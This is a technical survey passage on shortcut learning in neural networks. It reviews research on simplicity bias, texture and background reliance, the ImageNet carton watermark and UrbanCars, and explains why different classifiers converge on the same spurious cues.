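One experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell small digits from large ones. Every picture carried a watermark from a set of patterns specific to its environment. The watermarks predicted the label very well, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. With a moderate amount of training data, the networks relied mainly on the shape of the digit, but with more data they switched to the watermarks. So a larger dataset from the same environments can make a network more dependent on the watermarks.

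Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found the same incentive in real medical data. In their data, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each institution. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

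A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the two combined. It reached only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within it, so much of the combined score probably came from telling the hospitals apart. In an experiment that supports this, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. A tenfold difference between the sources improved performance on new images from those two, but not on images from Indiana.

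Unlike the three pastures, the hospital predicts the label by itself. Each pasture in the calculation has equal numbers of cows and camels, so knowing the pasture helps only in combination with the ground. The word "wasn't" in Eisenstein's reviews is like the pasture, since it changes how the reader should interpret "great".

### Sorting the artifacts

Artifacts in images and text relate to the label in different ways. Texture is part of the object. An elephant on a beach still has wrinkled skin, so a change of scenery doesn't break the link between texture and label. The link fails for a line drawing or a smooth statue of an elephant, so whether texture is spurious depends on whether the model has to recognise those.

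Background only accompanies the object, and the association can arise in more than one way. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three origins for spurious features: the label produces the feature, a hidden common cause influences both, or the selection of examples makes some combinations more frequent. Farming, for example, is a common cause that puts cows and pasture in the same place. Selection also contributes if photographers prefer cows in green fields to cows in sheds. Selection can create a link that does not exist outside the data. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict a film's rating in the dataset even if it doesn't among films in general.

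Annotators' wording and watermarks are by-products of data collection. Annotators asked to write a sentence that contradicts another often just negate it, and *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that the resulting correlation between negation and contradiction does not appear in text from more natural conditions. But "not" also changes a sentence's meaning, so part of its link to the label is legitimate. Watermarks have no legitimate link to the label, and neither do the traces an X-ray machine leaves on its images, which could reveal that a patient has COVID-19 if the hospital keeps that machine in its COVID ward. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests such traces as one explanation for why networks could still exploit an X-ray's source after the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs and removed several other clues.

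The origin of a shortcut may matter less than whether the data show that it is unstable. Grunenwald and colleagues created shortcuts of all three kinds in three text collections and then reversed them at test time. A training method that compares environments beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points. However, the method cannot detect that a shortcut is unstable if it is equally strong in both training environments. The test was also artificial, because the researchers created the shortcuts by inserting words or selecting examples.

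### Is every feature spurious somewhere?

Even a cow's outline is an unreliable sign of a cow in a field of life-size plastic cows. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to hold in every possible dataset to count as non-spurious, all correlations would be spurious, because each one fails in some possible dataset. Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition has nearly this result, since context can change the effect of almost any word. In practice, they count a feature as non-spurious if its probability of sufficiency is high.

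Other researchers limit which environments count. Arjovsky and colleagues allow only "valid interventions", which can change the inputs but must preserve the average relation between the label and its direct causes. If annotators label photographs by looking at the animal, replacing the grass with sand is a valid intervention, but teaching the annotators a new meaning of "cow" is not. Veitch and colleagues similarly keep the causal relations and the share of each label fixed, and let only the non-causal associations vary. Both approaches classify the grass, but not the animal's outline, as spurious.

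But these limits require knowledge of what causes the label, which is often what the researcher wanted to find out. Even the direction of causation can be unclear. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue in which one student reports the view that the digit a writer has in mind causes the handwritten image. The other replies that the image causes the label, because annotators look at the image and then choose the label.

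The objection defeats any definition that calls a feature spurious without specifying an environment. The relational definition survives because it can accept that every feature is spurious for some label in some environment. Somebody still has to choose the environments, and the available data may not represent them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines when stability across a few training environments extends to a broader set, which is not guaranteed. But the choice of environments need not be arbitrary. For example, the developer of a camera system for farms can reasonably ignore environments with plastic cows, but not those with snow.

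## Simplicity: why different learners pick the same cue

If the grass and the animal's outline identify cows equally well in the training data, accuracy cannot explain why so many networks rely on the grass. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions rather than complex ones that fit the training data equally well. Networks that share this bias will tend to rely on the same cue, whether or not it is a good one.

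The explanation depends on what "simple" means. The main experiments use three measures:

- Number of linear pieces: how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes must have if a rule uses only that feature.
- Availability: how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Researchers contrast this with predictivity, which is how well the feature predicts the label.
- Description length: how many bits it takes to write down a rule that uses the feature.

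### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. Each example was a list of numbers, and any one of them was enough to identify the label. For the simple feature, positive numbers meant one class and negative numbers the other, so a rule needed only one threshold. For a complex feature, the two classes alternated in five bands along the number line, so a rule needed four thresholds.

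In one experiment, every example had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. The researchers trained a network with 2,000 hidden units, then shuffled the values of some features among the test examples to break their link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex features at once made no difference. Networks could still learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers left the simple feature out.

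The same thing happened with images. The researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four image networks with different architectures (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) all relied on the digit alone, and shuffling the vehicles did not change their answers. Yet GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

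Nothing in the training data made the digit a better answer than the vehicle. The four architectures agreed because digits are easier to learn, so their agreement does not show that the pictures were really about digits. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks did not help, since the combined predictions still did not depend on the complex features. For each of several architectures, Shah and colleagues also computed a small, fixed change to the input that would make the network misclassify it. In the number datasets, this change was essentially the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and nearly all of it affected the simple feature.

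The preference can persist even when the simple feature is less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while each complex feature predicted it every time. Networks of six different sizes still did not use the complex features, and they classified about 95% of new examples correctly. Their accuracy on the training data was at least 98%, so they had fitted many of the exceptions individually without learning the rule that explained them.

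These datasets are artificial, and the researchers only hypothesise that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. They also did not count linear pieces for the digits and vehicles, but treated the digit as the simple feature by analogy.

### What makes a feature easy to extract

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) measured ease directly by testing how well a simple linear classifier could recover an object's colour, shape or texture from the numbers an untrained network computes. The network's weights are random, but those numbers still depend on the picture. In two standard architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture.

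They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these features each identified the label perfectly. The networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, which was the same order as before training. The weaker feature sometimes became harder to recover than it had been in the untrained network. But networks trained on ordinary photographs often favour texture over shape, so which feature is easier depends on the pictures as well as the network.

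In another experiment, each example was a list of 32 ones and zeros. Half of the list contained an easy feature that a single layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard feature that required combining inputs nonlinearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but networks relied more on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. They were trained on only 256 examples, and this might have changed with more data.

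Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated two hidden numbers for each example, a core feature and a shortcut feature, and multiplied each by a constant that set its strength in the input. This scaling does not change how well a feature predicts the label, so it would not affect an ideal classifier.

When two features were each 90% predictive, neural networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the other feature, they relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, even if it was only 85% predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in networks without nonlinear units.

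The researchers also derived an approximate rule for wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's strength and μ its predictivity, measured as the average example's distance from the class boundary in standard deviations. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their strengths. A network of ReLU units, a common type of nonlinear unit, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ. If one feature is 90% predictive (μ ≈ 1.28) and the other 85% (μ ≈ 1.04), the ReLU network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature when that feature is more than about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation uses several approximations, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact threshold.

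This matters for the argument from agreement because Hermann and colleagues count redundancy as a form of strength. A network can pick up a feature more easily if it appears in many places in the input. In a fully connected network, k identical copies of a feature act like one copy √k times as strong. A factor of 64 therefore corresponds to 4,096 copies, the number of pixels in a 64-by-64 patch. Pixels of real grass are only roughly alike, but there are often far more than 4,096 of them.

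Experiments with images support this. In one, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A ResNet-18 network relied more on the circle as it grew relative to the square. At a size ratio of 4, the network relied on the circle too much, even when the circle was less predictive. Another experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown on the wrong background.

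These results support the second premise of the argument from agreement, that many learners pick up redundant information. But in images of cows, the grass in the background is usually more redundant than the cow, so learners are more likely to pick up the grass.

### How the preferred cue changes with more data

The theory by Marty and colleagues adds the amount of training data to the explanation. It starts from the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. Imagine that Alice wants to send Bob the labels for N pictures that he already has. She first sends a rule for predicting the labels, then whatever extra information he needs to correct its predictions. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the cost is

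cost = model bits + N × excess label bits.

The model bits describe the rule. The excess label bits are how many more bits Alice needs per label, on average, than she would with the best possible predictor. She sends the rule only once, but its inaccuracy adds bits for every picture, so a complex rule is worth sending only if there are enough pictures. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule that requires the fewest bits in total.

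As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are three rules for telling cows from camels. The first uses only the ground, which matches the animal in 95% of pictures, leaving about 0.3 bits of uncertainty per label. The second uses the animal's outline, which is sometimes hard to see. The third also uses small marks that each camera leaves on its pictures. These marks identify the environment, and therefore how reliable the ground is as a cue there.

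| Rule | Model bits | Excess bits per label | Cost for 1,000 pictures | Cost for 10,000 pictures | Cost for 1,000,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 100 | 0.3 | **400** | 3,100 | 300,100 |
| Outline | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | **2,000** | 101,000 |
| Outline, ground and camera marks | 11,000 | 0 | 11,000 | 11,000 | **11,000** |

The cheapest rule in each column is in bold. The switch from the ground to the outline comes where their costs are equal:

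100 + 0.3N = 1,000 + 0.1N, so N_min = 900/0.2 = 4,500 pictures.

The switch from the outline to the rule with camera marks comes at

1,000 + 0.1N = 11,000, so N_max = 10,000/0.1 = 100,000 pictures.

Between N_min and N_max, the network relies on the core feature, the outline. Below N_min it has too little data to justify learning the outline, and above N_max it has enough to justify memorising the camera marks, which will be useless or misleading with a new camera. More data from the same sources can therefore make a network more reliable at first and less reliable later.

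The range depends on the cues. If the ground were more predictive and needed only 0.15 bits per label, N_min would rise to 18,000. If it predicted the label as well as the outline did, the network would never switch to the outline alone, however much data it had. This fits the experiments in which Shah and colleagues made every feature fully predictive. Adding environments with cows on sand makes the ground rule less accurate, which lowers N_min. The range would disappear if the third rule took only 1,400 bits, because the network would then switch directly from the ground to the third rule at about 4,300 pictures.

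To test the theory, Marty and colleagues measured the model bits for neural networks. They trained networks on larger and larger datasets in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra error on new examples until the networks had learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. The measure can predict which feature a network will use when several are available, but it does not explain why some features take fewer examples to learn than others. A feature can also be simple for one learner and complex for another.

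For the first switch, the researchers coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the label in 75% of pictures, while the shape always did. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. For the second switch, they used the watermarked digits described earlier. The watermarks revealed the environment, which helped because red meant a large digit in one environment and a small digit in the other. Giving a network more watermark patterns to memorise delayed the switch.

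Across all versions of both tests, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. This strongly supports the theory, but only for small, fully connected networks and toy images. The observed switches were also gradual, with networks using both cues for a while.

The researchers suggest that pretraining on varied data could lower N_min, because a network that already recognises outlines needs fewer bits to learn the outline rule. But in the larger models that Gairola and colleagues tested, more pretraining data did not narrow the gap on unusual pairings.

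### How an easy feature suppresses a harder one

The compression theory predicts which rule a network learns but not how training produces it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) works out the whole process mathematically for one simple case.

Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two values differ and negative if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone gives any information about the label, just as neither "great" nor "wasn't" did in Eisenstein's restaurant reviews. The third value is a spurious feature that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

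The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer by the standard method, stochastic gradient descent. At first, its weights for the spurious feature and for the XOR rule grew at a similar percentage rate. But the spurious feature predicted the label by itself, which gave its weights an extra push at each step that was larger by a factor of about √d. The spurious feature soon determined nearly all of the network's answers. The network then classified most examples correctly with high confidence, so they produced very little error for it to learn from, and the weights for the XOR rule almost stopped growing.

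The proof shows that, as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and 0% on the rest. This happens even with enough data to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. The probability of this outcome also approaches 1, so networks with different random seeds will almost always learn the same wrong rule. Gurnee and colleagues used agreement between seeds to find important features, but here the feature that networks share is spurious.

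The proof requires the share of counterexamples, λ, to fall towards zero as d grows. In simulations where λ was constant and large enough, the networks eventually learned the XOR rule too. They learned it in separate neurons and kept the spurious feature. In a simplified model with one neuron, the core feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 when λ is 10% but only 0.09 when λ is 1%. Networks may therefore be able to learn the right rule from a few counterexamples, but only after much longer training.

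*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Truong and Truong, 2026) offers a different account of when networks abandon shortcuts. It attributes the change to weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a network's weights throughout training. If a shortcut needs larger weights than the core rule, this shrinking should eventually push the network from the shortcut to the core rule.

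The evidence for this is weak. The paper is inconsistent about which rule needs the larger weights. Its main image experiment, which put coloured borders around photographs, did not show the predicted relation between weight decay and delay. On pictures without borders, light weight decay gave 58% to 69% accuracy, and the intermediate amount that was supposed to encourage the change gave 55% to 58%. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-performing group stayed below 10% at every setting.

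The border experiment shows how much exceptions matter. When the border colour matched the label in half of the training pictures, accuracy on pictures without borders was 78%. When it matched in 95% of them, accuracy was 58.5%, and when it always matched, accuracy was 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

### Learning a feature without using it

A network that relies on a shortcut may still contain the core feature. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson based a method called last-layer retraining on this idea. The last layer of a typical classifier combines the features from earlier layers into an answer. Engineers keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain only the last one, using data in which the shortcut is less reliable. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumes the network has learned both features and only weighted them wrongly. They add that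 the assumption still lacks a theoretical justification, although both features coexisted in some of their simulations.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) seem to contradict this assumption in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, concluding that deeper layers "forget" core features. They trained pairs of image networks together, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut, with some layers shared within each pair. This let them measure how much of the shortcut's damage remained when only the later layers learned from clean data.

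Most of the damage came from the last layer, which accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in pretrained networks trained with the more reliable shortcuts. ResNet-18 misclassified 2.1% of clean Waterbirds test images after training on clean data, and 18.2% after training with the shortcut. The last layer accounted for 67% of that difference, so training it on clean data would lower the error rate to about 7%. These results largely agree with the idea behind last-layer retraining. Most of this forgetting is a failure to use core features that the network still encodes, though the earlier layers do lose some information.

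These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they probably had useful features for recognising birds and other objects before they were trained on data containing the shortcut. A network trained from scratch may never acquire the core feature. In the experiment with lists of ones and zeros, Hermann and Lampinen could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that were using it.

Researchers who compare networks therefore need to distinguish shared features from shared answers. Finding a detector for cow outlines in many networks does not show that any of them uses it to identify cows. Networks that give the same wrong answer for a cow on a beach may still contain enough information to recognise it.

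### Changing which cue is easy

Simplicity bias depends on how engineers design and train networks. One important choice is the activation function, which each unit applies to its input before passing the result on. ReLU, the standard example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find activation functions that favoured particular cues.

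Their test used pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues, but with ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With no other change to the network, one activation function made it rely more on the photograph and another made it favour the digit.

The reversal was only partial. The network remained less accurate on the photographs than one trained on photographs alone, and with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. The search also used examples in which only the desired cue was informative, so the researchers had to know in advance which cue they wanted.

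The same study helps explain why so many networks share a bias. For ordinary image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended with an activation function very similar to the widely used GeLU. Teney and colleagues suggest that the field settled on such functions by trial and error, largely because they worked well on images. But a search that started from zero ended with a very different, wave-like function that worked about as well. Networks from different laboratories may therefore agree partly because their designers adopted the same kind of function, even though it isn't the only good one.

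The cue a network relies on also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the weights at each step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that high learning rates made networks rely less on spurious features across a range of datasets and architectures. In one dataset, each picture showed two digits, and the network had to identify the dimmer one. The brighter digit matched the label in 97.5% of the training pictures. Networks relied more on the bright digit when the learning rate was low and more on the dim digit when it was high.

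The researchers trace this effect to the training pictures where the shortcut fails. At a high learning rate, a network that relies on the shortcut makes very confident mistakes on these pictures, and those mistakes appear to be important in moving the network towards the core feature. The training data must therefore include some of these exceptions, because relying on the bright digit would never cause a mistake if it always matched the label.

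### What simplicity predicts about agreement

Learners that share a bias will tend to agree on whichever sufficiently predictive cue is easiest for them, whether it is core or spurious. When Hermann and colleagues enlarged the circle in their pictures, the network relied more on the circle's colour, even though the colour predicted the label exactly as well as before. The increased reliance came from the circle's size, so it was not evidence that the colour was meaningful.

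Simplicity bias is one of the main explanations for why neural networks work well on new data, and Teney and colleagues accept that it is very effective on average. Defenders of the argument from agreement could cite this as evidence that simple patterns are more likely to be real. But an average over many tasks does not help much in choosing between two cues in one dataset. If that dataset contains an easy artifact, the same bias favors the artifact.

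Simplicity should also affect how often networks share artifacts, which the argument from agreement leaves open. Many networks should pick up large, uniform backgrounds and simple colour cues, while a set of a hundred arbitrary watermark patterns should matter only in networks with enough data to memorise it. Researchers could therefore be more suspicious of a shared feature if it is especially easy to extract, particularly since Hermann and Lampinen found that easy features can dominate the scores that measure how similar two networks are.

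Simplicity explains less when the learners have different biases. Suppose one network learns the digit more easily and another learns the photograph more easily, but both rely on the photograph. Ease alone cannot explain why the first network does so. Its training data may have contained enough exceptions to make the digit unreliable, and the agreement would then be evidence about the data as well as the networks.

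## Texture and background: what image classifiers share

Most of the experiments on simplicity used artificial pictures, such as digits stacked on photographs. Nobody plants the cues in ordinary photographs, so researchers have to find out whether each cue is redundantly encoded and whether different networks learn it. Some cues have only one of these properties.

### Recognising objects from small patches

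*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a network that cannot use an object's overall shape. BagNet divides a picture 224 pixels wide into small overlapping patches, computes how strongly each patch supports each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and averages the results. The position of a patch makes no difference, so five unconnected wheels would count as better evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

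With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of pictures. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, which matches AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network that takes the whole picture as input.

A single patch need not be enough to identify the label. Suppose one patch lets a classifier choose correctly between two animals 60% of the time. Alone, it leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the label fails the redundancy condition at any reasonable tolerance. But if a picture had 49 such patches with independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 92% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because neighbouring patches resemble each other. The BagNet results show that evidence for the label is spread over the picture in many weak pieces, and that a classifier can combine them without using their spatial arrangement.

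Not all of this evidence is texture. The most informative patches included beaks and the text on book covers. For the tench, the fish in the angler's photograph discussed earlier, the patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people pose for photographs holding up their catch.

Ordinary networks behave somewhat like BagNets. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures to destroy their overall shapes but keep their local patterns, the accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. Deeper networks combined information from distant parts of the picture more than VGG-16 did.

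### Texture against shape

The best-known evidence for a texture bias is the cue-conflict experiment that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly used texture.

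Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the supposed texture often included colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so it appeared in more places than the shape cue. Given what Hermann and colleagues found about repeated cues, this alone could tip a network towards texture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

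Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture by smoothing away fine detail, colour by converting pictures to greyscale, and shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the blocks. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the whole object (global shape), and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up its parts (local shape). The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

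| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depends mostly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduces that dependence without changing the architecture. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, comes closest to people.

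Cue-conflict tests measure which cue a network follows when shape and texture indicate different labels, while suppression tests measure how well it performs without one of them. In ordinary photographs both cues indicate the same label, so a network that prefers texture could still lose little accuracy when texture is suppressed, because it can use shape instead. A small loss under suppression is therefore weak evidence that a network was not using the suppressed cue.

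The suppression was also uneven. In a check on 800 pictures, smoothing with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, by the researchers' own measures, while 6-by-6 shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling creates block edges that do not appear in the training images, a limitation that Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. The shuffled blocks still contained plenty of evidence, since they were about 37 pixels wide and a BagNet does well with patches of 33 pixels. The unfamiliar edges may help explain why the basic ResNet-50 apparently could not use that evidence.

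Some evidence still supports the older view. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) examined frequencies, which describe how coarse or fine the patterns in a picture are. It tested ResNets and vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks. For some ImageNet classes, these models relied mainly on a few dominant frequencies. They did better on these classes than on others in ordinary tests, but worse when tested on drawings and other renditions that lack the original texture. The paper calls these frequency shortcuts a cause of texture bias.

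The evidence still supports a weaker version of the original claim, that many ImageNet networks, especially older ones with basic training, rely on local detail more than people do. Geirhos and colleagues already wrote of "object textures and other local structures" in their 2020 paper. The stronger claim, that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards surface texture, has not held up well. The features a network relies on also depend on its training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on satellite and aerial images, it relied heavily on texture, which seems reasonable for classes such as fields and residential areas. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour.

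### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured what an image's background reveals about the object's class and how networks use that information. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, vehicles and fish, and made versions of the pictures without the object or with a different background.

Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40% to 50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may have come from the objects, because the researchers covered them up and the size of the covered area is a clue to the size of the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on the background pictures, apparently by using this clue.

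So the background carries real but limited information about the label. The type of background is usually much easier to recover, often from a small area. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) reports an extreme case, in which a network classified face photographs far more accurately than chance from a 20-by-20-pixel square cut from the top left corner of each.

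Xiao and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks use backgrounds by pasting each object onto a background from another picture. In one version the new background came from the same class, and in the other it came from a random class. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of a misleading background.

All ten networks in the main comparison lost accuracy. The five trained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14 percentage points, and the five trained only on the nine classes lost 13 to 22. ResNet-50 lost 6 points with full ImageNet training and 14 with nine-class training. In the researchers' tests, neither finer classes nor more data explained much of the advantage of full ImageNet training.

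The most misleading backgrounds had a far larger effect than the average one. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network assign the picture to the background's class. The more accurate networks generally lost less accuracy when the background changed, even though they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17 points but lowered it somewhat on the originals.

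These are networks from 2020 and earlier, but context still matters to newer models, as Gairola and colleagues found with unusual pairings of objects.

### The watermark on the cartons

Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person. *Mark My Words* (2023) credits earlier work with discovering this link, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG-16 uses it. The same pictures often have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner, but networks probably do not use those, because standard preprocessing crops off the edges.

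*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested how widely networks share the cue by adding a similar watermark to every picture in ImageNet's validation set, where the carton pictures have none. The added watermark used different characters from those on the cartons, so a network could not simply recognise a familiar name. ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across 19 models was 10.7 points.

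These losses overstate the shortcut's effect, because a watermark also covers part of the picture. ResNet-50's average predicted probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, far less than its accuracy fell. The carton pictures are better evidence, because a watermark that only covered part of the picture would make cartons harder to recognise. All 19 models instead recognised more cartons with the watermark than without it, with an average gain of 26.7 points.

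The models had different architectures and training methods, and some had learned from billions of pictures. CLIP models gained 12 to 16 points. LAION, one of the web collections used to train such models, also contains cartons with watermarks, so the cue exists outside ImageNet. But the evidence for CLIP is weaker than it looks, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a 12-point gain amounts to six pictures. In one of the CLIP models, the probability of "carton" on these pictures also rose by less than 2 points.

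The watermark is an easy, high-contrast pattern that recurs in many pictures of cartons, so it is redundant across examples. It is hardly redundant within a picture, because a patch over the middle would remove it, whereas a patch over a cow would leave the surrounding grass visible.

A shortcut of this kind may still be spread across the network's layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov added watermarks to small photographs and trained four architectures on them. No single block of layers accounted for the whole effect in any of them, though the early layers did most of the encoding of the spurious feature.

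### Why suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. Given the type of car, the two cues are independent.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 gained or lost when one or both cues were wrong. The correction in the middle rows discards training pictures until the chosen cue no longer predicts the car.

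| Training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Corrected for background only | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Corrected for object only | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Corrected for both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Correcting for one cue made the network rely much more on the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

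The redundancy between the two cues is a reason to expect this. A learner that ignores the car itself and uses the cues as well as possible starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. Either cue alone reduces this to 0.29 bits, and both together reduce it to 0.12 bits. If the learner already uses the background, adding the object reduces the uncertainty by only 0.29 − 0.12 = 0.17 bits. If the background no longer helps, the object reduces it by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, about four times as much. Each cue adds little while the other is available, so an ordinary test can make both look less important than they are.

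The same calculation explains the last column of the first row. When only one cue is wrong, the two cancel out and the answer depends on the car. When both are wrong, they favour the wrong answer by 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, so the network needs very clear evidence from the car to answer correctly.

A real network's reliance on each cue changes during training. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Methods that try to identify the shortcut automatically from a partly trained network therefore fail, because they find whichever cue dominates at that moment.

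The evidence from ImageNet is more modest. Training on pictures with altered textures increased the carton effect from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures. Training with added watermarks reduced the overall loss from watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points and left the reliance on texture and background almost unchanged. This lack of change would be expected under the redundancy argument, because the watermark is a cue for only one class and other cues have little to replace when it stops being useful.

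Correcting for both cues in UrbanCars worked, but making every combination equally common left only about 1% of the training pictures, and ordinary accuracy fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Li and colleagues' method, the Last Layer Ensemble, kept it at 96.7%. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture and uses another classifier to set each layer's weight. Engineers still have to know which shortcuts to alter. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that any set of such edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that there was no theory of when fixing one shortcut strengthens another. In general, an algorithm also cannot identify the shortcuts from the training data alone, because two causal accounts can fit the same data but differ on which feature is stable.

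### Naming the dataset

Pictures from the same dataset can share features that reveal their source. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) revived a 2011 test in which a network has to name the collection a picture came from. They used three large internet collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, whose makers had tried to cover a wide range of subjects. After training on a million pictures from each, the best network correctly named the source of 84.7% of new pictures. Chance is 33.3%, and 20 machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse the training pictures.

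Five architectures, from AlexNet to modern ones, scored between 77.8% and 84.7%. A tiny network with 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%, though ResNet-50 has about 25 million. The networks had not merely memorised pictures. When Liu and He split a single collection into three random parts, networks could memorise which part each picture belonged to if there were few enough pictures, but they did no better than chance on new ones.

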